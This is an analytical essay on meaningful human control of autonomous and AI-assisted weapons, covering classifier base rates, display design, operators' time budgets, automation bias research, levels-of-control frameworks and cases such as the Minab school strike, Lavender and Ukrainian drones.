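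P(hostile | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

Under veto control, a system that attacked every flagged track would fire at 49 harmless aircraft unless the supervisor stopped it 49 times.

The chance that a flagged track is hostile depends on the share of all tracks that are hostile. On a day when 200 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same classifier flags 230, and 190 of those (83%) are hostile. If engineers calibrate it on exercises full of simulated attackers, its confidence figures will be far too high in peacetime near a busy air route. The screen should therefore state the conditions under which its figure is valid.

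Many people misjudge such problems when they see percentages. For *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors got 10% right when the problems used percentages and 46% right when they used counts of patients. "19 of the last 68 flags were hostile" is therefore likely to be clearer to the supervisor than "95% accurate". But the doctors still got more than half the problems wrong with counts, so the software should do the arithmetic.

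### Conflicting sensors and unfamiliar objects

Agreement from a second sensor can greatly raise the probability that a flagged track is hostile. Suppose a camera-based classifier has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would also flag about 18 of the 19 hostile tracks, but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones. A track that both flag is hostile about 88% of the time, up from 28% with one classifier.

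Adding a second classifier doesn't help if both depend on the same bad input. Two programs that read the same radar will often make the same mistake, and so will a neighbouring unit that has copied the label over a data link. The screen should show the original source of each piece of evidence. If a neighbouring unit's label came from this post's own radar, the screen should show the label and the radar reading as one piece of evidence.

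When sensors give conflicting readings, merging them into one figure hides the conflict. Suppose the radar profile suggests a fighter at 90%, the radio code suggests an airliner, and the software combines them into "fighter, 60%". Two weak sensors that both faintly suggest a fighter could produce the same 60%. The supervisor would need to call air traffic control in the first case, but get a better look at the aircraft in the second. A display can distinguish the two cases by giving each source a short row, such as "Radar: fighter. Radio: airliner. Camera: no view." It should include the missing camera view because the supervisor may otherwise assume that the camera supports the classification. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster response, where operators see data that software has already filtered, combined and scored.

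A classifier trained only on fighters, airliners and helicopters divides 100% among those three categories, even when the object is something else. It might label a weather balloon "helicopter, 91%" because a balloon resembles a helicopter more than the other two. Operators therefore can't rely on a low percentage to tell them that an object is unfamiliar to the classifier. Designers can add a second program that measures how much the input differs from everything in the training data. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the screen would show "Unlike any training example: no classification" without a percentage.

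This check also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of familiar tracks, it will withhold a label from about ten ordinary aircraft on the quiet day above. An enemy may also build a decoy that closely resembles something familiar. Designers of an autonomous weapon must also decide what the system does when it withholds a label. The safest rule for civilians is that the system may not attack the object without an operator's approval, but waiting for approval delays the defenders if the object is a new kind of missile.

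### Old data and the school in Minab

Every label has at least three ages: the time since a sensor last detected the object, the time since the software classified it, and the age of the stored record used to classify it. At the air-defence post, the time since the last detection matters most, because an aircraft can travel 15 kilometres in a minute. For buildings, the age of the record can matter more. If a satellite photographed a building this morning but the record of its use is ten years old, a display that shows only the newer date makes the record look current.

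On 28 February 2026, during the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to a *New York Times* report that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

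In October the Pentagon was still calling its inquiry ongoing, and officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what is public therefore comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts of the old data agree with one another and with satellite images that anyone can inspect. In 2013 the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base were a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. It is reasonable to accept that an outdated record contributed to the strike, and to be more cautious about everything else.

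The fullest account of the school strike is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times (2026). An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

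Adding a warning about old data may not be enough, because in another account, from CNN's sources, such warnings already existed. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports the sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts calling for fresh verification, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Two sources said the reason was "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Both accounts can be true. The warnings may have been in the databases, while people working in Maven took a screen without warnings to mean that the software had checked the data.

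Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. If most records on a list carry the same "needs review" mark, the mark can't help anyone pick out the school. The analyst's note would have been far more informative, because it concerned this one site and contradicted its label. A better entry might have read: "Military use last confirmed 2013. Analyst reported changes 2019. Not reviewed since." (The first date is invented.) Engineers would have had to connect the two systems to show this entry.

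Someone must also have the authority and time to act on the warning. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. A person familiar with the work said that since the strike, Palantir has added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some. The functions may well help, but they will also give users a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is sound.

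### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

According to Puscas, researchers judge an explanation by whether it is complete and logical, whether it improves the user's mental model, and whether it helps the user do the job. For a weapon, the last of these should count most, especially whether the explanation helps the operator stop more wrong attacks. Puscas warns that explanations can persuade people when they should be checking further.

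In an early experiment, reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet, Scott Peterson and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation made the errors seem understandable but didn't help the students recognize new ones.

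Telling people how often the system is right has worked better. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) gave 24 participants a simulated aid that queries a target's transponder. If no reply came, the aid reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied how reliable this answer was and told half of the participants its reliability. Those participants matched their reliance to the aid's reliability better than those who had to work it out.

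Where the figure appears also seems to matter. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), a follow-up by Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, people relied on such an aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately. These were small simulator studies in which people decided for themselves whether to shoot. Puscas also cites research in which information about uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from a machine. The experiment with uncrewed vehicles described earlier found no such benefit.

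The largest tests come from outside the military. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from case notes and chest X-rays. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
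| From a sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians could have noticed the bias when the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, but most evidently did not use them that way. An operator who sees a highlighted patch on an aircraft has less time than a clinician and probably knows less about what the patch should contain.

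Even a perfectly faithful explanation can make it harder for people to notice a system's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Participants who could see the whole formula were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at.

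In one encouraging study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed its results to 27 graduate students, ten of whom trusted it. After the explanation tool LIME highlighted the snow, only three did. These students had studied machine learning, saw several cases together and were not under attack, so the study supports using such explanations to find faults before a weapon enters service more than using them during an attack.

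Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it saves the person checking the system's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 731 people and a set of mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In hard mazes, explanations made the computer's answer much easier to verify, and people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes, explanations made no such difference, since people could check the answer about as quickly without them. For track 27, the supervisor can confirm "no reply on the civilian radio code; nearest scheduled flight is 20 minutes late" with one call, which she can't do with a bar marked "+0.40".

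## Giving operators time to understand and decide

The supervisor at the hypothetical post might find out whether a track is a delayed airliner by calling air traffic control, but only if she has time. Her time budget is the number of seconds left for human judgement after sensing, processing and the weapon's own delays.

Suppose a threat closes on the post at 300 metres per second. The radar detects it at 15 kilometres, and the system must have a decision before it is 6 kilometres away, a limit that already allows for the launcher's delay and the interceptor's flight. The threat covers those 9 kilometres in 30 seconds. Detection and classification take 8 seconds, so her time budget is

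(15,000 − 6,000) / 300 − 8 = 22 seconds.

If three such threats arrive together, she has about 7 seconds for each.

### How the supervisor spends 22 seconds

The times in this table are invented, but most of them are probably optimistic.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 2 |
| Leaving her other task and taking in the situation | 6 |
| Reading the track's details | 3 |
| Looking up the flight schedule | 10 |
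| Judging whether the classification is right | 5 |
| Pressing a button and seeing that the command worked | 2 |
| Total | 28 |

The operator is six seconds over her time limit. If she skips checking the schedule, she finishes with four seconds to spare, but she has relied entirely on what the system told her. Operators in a hurry will tend to drop this outside check first because it takes longest, although it is the only step that brings in independent evidence. A 20-second call to a neighbouring unit would use nearly all the time she has.

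Three simultaneous threats are harder to handle than one would expect from the average of 7 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the alert and take in the situation, which leaves 14 for all three tracks. Reading, judging and acting take 10 seconds per track, even without the schedule. She can deal with one track properly, and then has only 4 seconds before the deadline for the other two.

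### Coming back to a task the machine has been doing

The supervisor may have been watching a quiet screen for hours before the alert. Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. An alarm helps because the supervisor no longer has to spot the threat herself, but she still has to work out what is happening.

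Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a person who has been uninvolved cannot regain enough situation awareness to react properly in time. They cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot suddenly handed control to the pilots. The crew had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, about 12 times as long as the supervisor has, but never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

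The best measurements of the delay come from cars that drive themselves part of the time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured understanding instead of action. They showed 34 people short videos of traffic, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. After 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, people got no noticeably better at remembering the cars' positions, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

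These figures don't transfer directly to the supervisor, because drivers look at a familiar kind of scene through a windscreen while she reads symbols. She has more training than most drivers but more to take in. Still, the two studies together suggest that a fast button press is poor evidence of understanding. A test that times only the press could make operators appear ready in 4 seconds when they need 15 to know which aircraft are climbing.

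### What happens to the tracks she doesn't reach

The system attacks neither of the two unexamined tracks under approval control and both under veto control, although the supervisor has done the same work in each case. Which default does less harm depends largely on how many of the flagged tracks are hostile.

The classifier described earlier flagged 68 tracks on a quiet day, of which 19 were hostile, and 230 on a day with many attackers, of which 190 were hostile. The next table applies those proportions to 100 incidents. In each, the supervisor examines one flagged track correctly and runs out of time to examine two others.

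| Result for the 200 unexamined tracks | Quiet day | Day with many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval control: attackers that get through | 56 | 165 |
| Veto control: harmless aircraft attacked | 144 | 35 |

Let p be the chance that an unexamined track is hostile, M the harm if an attacker gets through, and W the harm of attacking something harmless. Firing by default does less expected harm only if

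p × M > (1 − p) × W.

M would have to be more than 2.6 times W on the quiet day, but only about a fifth of W on the other day. Three fast tracks arriving together may also be more likely to be hostile than the average track that day, which would strengthen the case for firing. But a commander who chooses veto control because of a week of attacks, and leaves it on after they stop, will then have the wrong default.

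The law of war also limits how far a commander may decide this by calculation. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and an operator who has run out of time is usually in doubt. This rule is less of an obstacle when the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard.

This is a reason to set the mode separately for each type of target, as on the panel described earlier. If time runs out on a track that could be a crewed aircraft, the system would hold fire but could sound the shelter alarm or launch decoys, neither of which requires certainty about the target. It could also offer the track to a second operator before the deadline, if one is free.

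A reversible hold would also help. Suppose the 6-kilometre limit leaves time for a second interceptor if the first misses. Holding until 4 kilometres gives the supervisor almost 7 more seconds but leaves time for only one interceptor. She will hesitate to press "hold" just to check something if doing so cancels the engagement for good.

Approval control is also weak when the queue grows, because an operator can clear it by pressing "yes" without examining anything. The system then attacks as it would under veto control, but the record shows that a person approved every attack.

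### The Tomahawk experiment

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, studied how people use recommendations when she helped design the interface for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Commanders would be able to redirect this missile in flight, for example toward an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in the air in one strike, too many for one controller to search easily for the best one to redirect.

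Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to redirect to a new target. Their printed table listed missiles down the side and targets across the top, and showed how much time was left to redirect each missile that could reach the new target. In one version, circles beside three candidate missiles also showed the software's rating of each, with a black circle for the best.

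Sixty-four engineering students trained for about 90 minutes, passed a quiz, and then solved one problem with the circles and one without. For half of the students, the software's recommendation was wrong because its algorithm could not take into account intelligence they had received. For example, a warning that another target will probably appear soon may be a reason to keep the best missile in reserve.

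The recommendations made the students significantly faster (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). They were equally fast whether a recommendation was right or wrong, so the conflicting intelligence did not slow them down. Having recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = .222), but students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). They apparently did not use the time they saved to check the recommendations.

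This is weaker evidence of automation bias than later writers sometimes suggest. The significant comparison is between right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show that students given a wrong recommendation did worse than they would have with none. The students worked on paper rather than a live display, and they chose which missile to send rather than whether to attack. Cummings and Guerlain write that the test does not establish cause and effect.

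They still changed the design so that the next prototype automatically found every missile that could reach the target but recommended none. That seems a sensible division of work, because finding missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead follows fixed rules, while choosing between them can depend on facts that only the controller knows. An operator of an autonomous weapon could benefit from the same kind of help under time pressure. The software would fetch the flight schedule and the nearest friendly positions, and she would decide what they meant.

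*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong automated directives, even though other readings contradicted them and they could have checked. In a later experiment by the same group, people who knew they would have to justify their decisions made fewer such mistakes. A weapon's supervisor could record her reasons after an attack, when doing so would not delay her decision. Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which examines Airbus and Boeing cockpits, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

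### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argues from this research that both approval control and veto control are unacceptable. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale from research on supervising machines into five levels. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, members of the same committee, use nearly the same levels but reach different verdicts. Their proposal is in Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

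| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Normal requirement |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Normal requirement |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible for targets that people mapped in advance, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
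| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Possible for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they settle on one interpretation and suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, tend to believe what they are told, and ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Stress and hurry disrupt deliberate reasoning, so an operator who has little time to veto an attack is left with automatic reasoning. Sharkey's example is the Patriot, whose crews had ten seconds to veto an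 attack, according to Cummings. He also argues that veto control reverses the law's protection of civilians, since the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

Sharkey rejects level 3 partly because of Cummings's Tomahawk work. But the students in the experiment above chose from three ranked candidates, which is closer to level 2, a level he is willing to accept. He does warn that ranked lists are particularly risky, so the result fits his general concern better than it fits his distinction between the two levels.

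Fast judgement can also be good judgement. The US Navy's studies found that experienced officers mostly recognise situations rather than reasoning them out. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can trust it when their surroundings are regular and they have had a lot of practice with good feedback. A supervisor who has worked through hundreds of realistic simulated attacks might meet those conditions for ordinary missiles, but she can't meet them for the rare false tracks she is there to catch.

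Amoroso and Tamburrini build on Sharkey's levels but object to setting one standard of control for all weapons. A gun that destroys incoming rockets over an empty sea raises different problems from a drone searching for vehicles in a city. They would require levels 1 and 2 by default and allow exceptions only by international agreement, taking account of the mission, the place and the weapon's behaviour. They think level 4 may be acceptable for three existing defences, the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Learning software, swarming and loitering (circling while the weapon searches for a target) would be reasons for more human control. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* adds that the default should be strict because nobody can be sure how such weapons will behave.

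Their version is more persuasive, but it needs a figure for time, which neither scale includes. An operator who has 20 minutes to approve one attack under level 3 can examine it much better than one who has 20 seconds to choose from a list under level 2. Sharkey makes sufficient time for deliberation a condition of meaningful control, but he does not say how much is sufficient, which would depend on what the operator has to check.

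Extensive human involvement does not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, but he thinks software that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped.

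### Ways to gain time, and what they cost

Earlier warning is the most direct way to give the supervisor more time. At 300 metres per second, every extra kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds. If the radar detected the threat at 30 kilometres, she would have 72 seconds instead of 22, enough for the schedule and a call. The curvature of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect low-flying threats. A radar 10 metres above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 10 metres from about 26 kilometres away, and raising the radar to 100 metres extends that to about 54 kilometres. But tall masts and balloons are expensive and easy to see, and a radar placed further forward is easier for the enemy to attack. Distant detections also tend to be less precise, so some of the extra time goes into sorting out doubtful tracks.

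Staff can make some judgements before activation. If they load the flight schedule into the system at the start of the shift, the display can show the nearest expected flight beside each track, which reduces the 10-second lookup to a 1-second glance. The steps in the earlier table then take 19 seconds, which fits within the time available. This takes preparation and upkeep. The display also needs actual departures as well as planned ones, or a late flight will mislead the supervisor as Flight 655 misled the crew of the Vincennes. An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them, for example by flying an attack drone along an airliner's route at the expected time.

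Limiting the area and duration of each activation reduces how many tracks the supervisor has to judge and how much can change while the weapon is on, though it does not extend the deadline for any decision. If an airliner crosses the defended area every 20 minutes, a 12-hour activation exposes 36 flights to a mistake, and a 30-minute activation exposes one or two. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that helped to popularise the idea of meaningful human control, argues that the law should require control over the time, duration and location of use. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, an American military study, similarly proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. Limits on area and duration leave gaps in the defence and add the work of renewing each permission. If renewals come every half-hour, operators may start to approve them without checking.

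Holding fire by default gains the most time when the target isn't moving toward anyone. A loitering drone that finds a vehicle can circle while its operator studies the images. Every minute uses fuel and gives the enemy a chance to shoot the drone down or drive the vehicle under cover, but the commander can often accept this. At the air-defence post, the people the operator is defending may die if the system holds fire by default.

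The supervisor can also lose less time after an alert if she is already following the situation when it sounds. Boulanin and colleagues report that people are much more engaged when they are looking for something than when they are only monitoring. She might therefore classify every tenth track herself before seeing the software's answer, which would also give her practice at disagreeing with it. The system would have to suspend this task during a real attack so that it didn't use up the time it was meant to save. Airports keep X-ray screeners alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons among real bags. Inserting fake tracks on the screen of a live weapon would be dangerous, because the system might fire at one or the supervisor might dismiss a real missile as a test.

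Changing supervisors every half-hour would limit the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured. But if each supervisor then spends 90 minutes on other work, the post needs four qualified people instead of one. A second person could telephone air traffic control while the supervisor reads the track. Cummings warns that people in groups tend to feel less responsible for the result, so each of the two should have a specific job.

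### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

A review may be short by choice rather than necessity. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each recommended target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said they knew that about 10% of the software's recommendations were wrong.

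The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence. Outlook India reports that the military still says human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

Both accounts could be true, because Israel described who took each step, while the officer described how long one step took. The officer is anonymous, though several anonymous sources described similar practices. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers rejected could settle much of the dispute.

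According to the officers, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and no missile was approaching the person who approved the strike. Suppose he reviewed 60 recommendations in a day, which fits the "dozens" he mentioned. At 20 seconds each, they would take 20 minutes. About six would be wrong, and confirming that the target is a man would catch hardly any of those. He could have spent three minutes on each and finished in three hours. The limit on his time was therefore how fast his superiors wanted targets and how much checking they thought each one needed.

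### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian developers have responded with software that keeps following an object after the operator has selected it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. If drones aborted their attacks whenever the link failed, an enemy could stop most of them with a jammer.

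Like the interceptors described earlier, such a drone leaves the choice of target to the operator, but she may not be able to stop the attack afterwards. Suppose she selects a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. If the link fails immediately, nobody can call off the attack during the 20-second flight, even if a child walks up to the truck. Her last moment of control is when she confirms the target, so the screen should show her then that the link is weak, how old the picture is, and whether the drone will continue the attack if the link fails.

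Other Ukrainian systems give people either less to decide or too much to check. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each attack. It also describes Avengers, software that can find up to 12,000 enemy objects a week in video, which people then have to validate. One analyst working nonstop would have 50 seconds for each. The article raises the question of when this checking stops being meaningful, but doesn't measure how well Ukrainian analysts do it. It also argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. That is plausible for small drones, which carry no people, especially when the defenders are short-staffed.

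### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the Russian strike of July 2026, operators apparently had no time to make decisions once the drone was on its way. Ukrainian investigators found no remote-control antennas on drones of this kind, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The computer's data were not encrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

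The drone never reached the propane tanks it had probably selected. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths did not result from the software misidentifying an object. An alert operator with a working link might have prevented the crash, but people had already decided, with as much time to think as they wanted, to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted in Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* called the drone a pre-programmed tool trained to track particular objects. If that is right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever chose the objects and the destination.

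### When there is no time for any judgement

Some attacks leave operators less time than they need to decide. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away and flying at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, about as long as a person needs just to react. Boulanin and colleagues note that active protection systems, which shoot down such rockets, work by themselves once the crew has switched them on, although the crew can switch them off if conditions change. No display could let someone approve or veto each shot in that time, so requiring approval would in effect ban the defence.

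Supporters of human control usually reply that people must then exercise judgement earlier, when they decide whether to switch the system on, where and for how long. Militaries have long used weapons this way. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that release smaller munitions over a group of targets. An operator chooses the group, and each smaller munition selects its own target within it.

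This reply works best when hardly anything harmless resembles the target and the surroundings change little before the shot. Both conditions usually hold for a rocket already flying at a vehicle, but they fail for a drone that searches a town for an hour. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) gives a legal reason for the same distinction. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. He argues that because the duty applies to the actual target, nobody can complete it when activating a weapon that has not yet selected one. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly reject a Dutch proposal to place human control at the planning stage, because planning can't deal with targets that appear later, especially among civilians.

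Moving judgement earlier also changes what the interface has to show. The crew of a protected vehicle has no time to act on a picture of the incoming rocket. But they can act before anyone shoots on a warning such as "People within 30 metres, protection still on", which matters because fragments may hit soldiers walking beside the vehicle when the system fires.

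## One operator supervising many weapons

A remotely piloted drone usually occupies at least one trained person. If weapons can fly, search and aim by themselves, one operator might supervise several. But each additional weapon leaves her less time for every decision.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one operator can supervise. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

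Take an invented unit of drones that circle over an area and look for enemy rocket launchers. Each can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While one drone works alone, she can attend to six others for 20 seconds each before she has to come back to it. She can therefore supervise seven:

FO = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7.

Mary Cummings, who worked on the Tomahawk interface, and Paul Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone may wait while the operator works out what it was doing, while she deals with others, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. If these waits (WT) add up to 20 seconds, each turn takes 40 seconds instead of 20, and the estimate falls to four:

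FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

In one simulation of several uncrewed aircraft, the estimate of how many aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67% when it included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator. The largest cause of these waits was operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed the operator only for exceptions, including the waits lowered the estimate by 36%.

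### Why the real limit is lower

With seven drones, the operator is busy for the whole 140-second cycle, and people don't work well at that pace. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the drone example, 70% of the cycle is 98 seconds, enough for four drones but not quite for five.

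Weapons also tend to need attention at the same time. If a convoy drives into the area, all seven drones may find a target within seconds. Under veto control with a 40-second countdown, the operator can examine two targets for 20 seconds each, and the other five drones attack without any human check. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the drones need attention one at a time.

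Fan-out also doesn't measure the quality of the operator's judgement. With a neglect time of 120 seconds, an operator who clicks "accept" after five seconds has a fan-out of 120 / 5 + 1 = 25, so careless checking looks like greater capacity. If telling a launcher from a fuel truck properly takes 60 seconds, her fan-out is three, or two if the 20 seconds of waiting are included. Neglect time can mislead in the same way if engineers measure it by how much ground a drone searches, because a drone that searches efficiently can still attack a school bus. For weapons, engineers should measure interaction time and neglect time in trials where operators have to catch wrong targets.

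Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a universal limit on the number of machines per operator is impractical, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour. A manufacturer's claim that one soldier can supervise 20 drones therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states what the soldier had to decide.

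The number of machines may also change during a mission as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map, in groups of 4 to 24. One drone vanished from each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had stayed the same, they tended to report more workload after a small drop and the same or less after a small increase. When the group grew or shrank by eight or more, these differences faded, but viewers were less accurate after increases.

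Hunt and colleagues found modest effects, and their participants only watched the drones. They suggest adding drones gradually, which seems sensible for weapons too. They also suggest large changes in the number of drones to "shock" operators out of workload left over from earlier. This is harder to recommend for weapons because some participants described feeling panicked when the number jumped.

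### Displays for groups

Designers can reduce the operator's work by letting her supervise groups instead of single machines. Each of the usual methods hides something.

| Method | What the operator sees or does | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol per swarm | Position, task and health of the group, with each unit available on request | A single unit that has strayed or failed |
| Pre-planned group actions | She picks an action such as "surround this building" and adjusts it | Which unit will do what, and the conditions that the planners assumed |
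| Display by exception | Only units that depart from the plan | Mistakes that the software doesn't recognise as departures |
| Attention queue | A list of the units that need her, most urgent first | Units that need her but have not asked |

A symbol that marks a swarm's average position can hide a stray drone. If 39 drones are in place and one is two kilometres away, the average position moves by only 50 metres. An outline around the whole group would stretch visibly toward the stray, and the software could also give any unit near a boundary its own symbol. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and similar summaries can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see single machines, for example to diagnose a fault.

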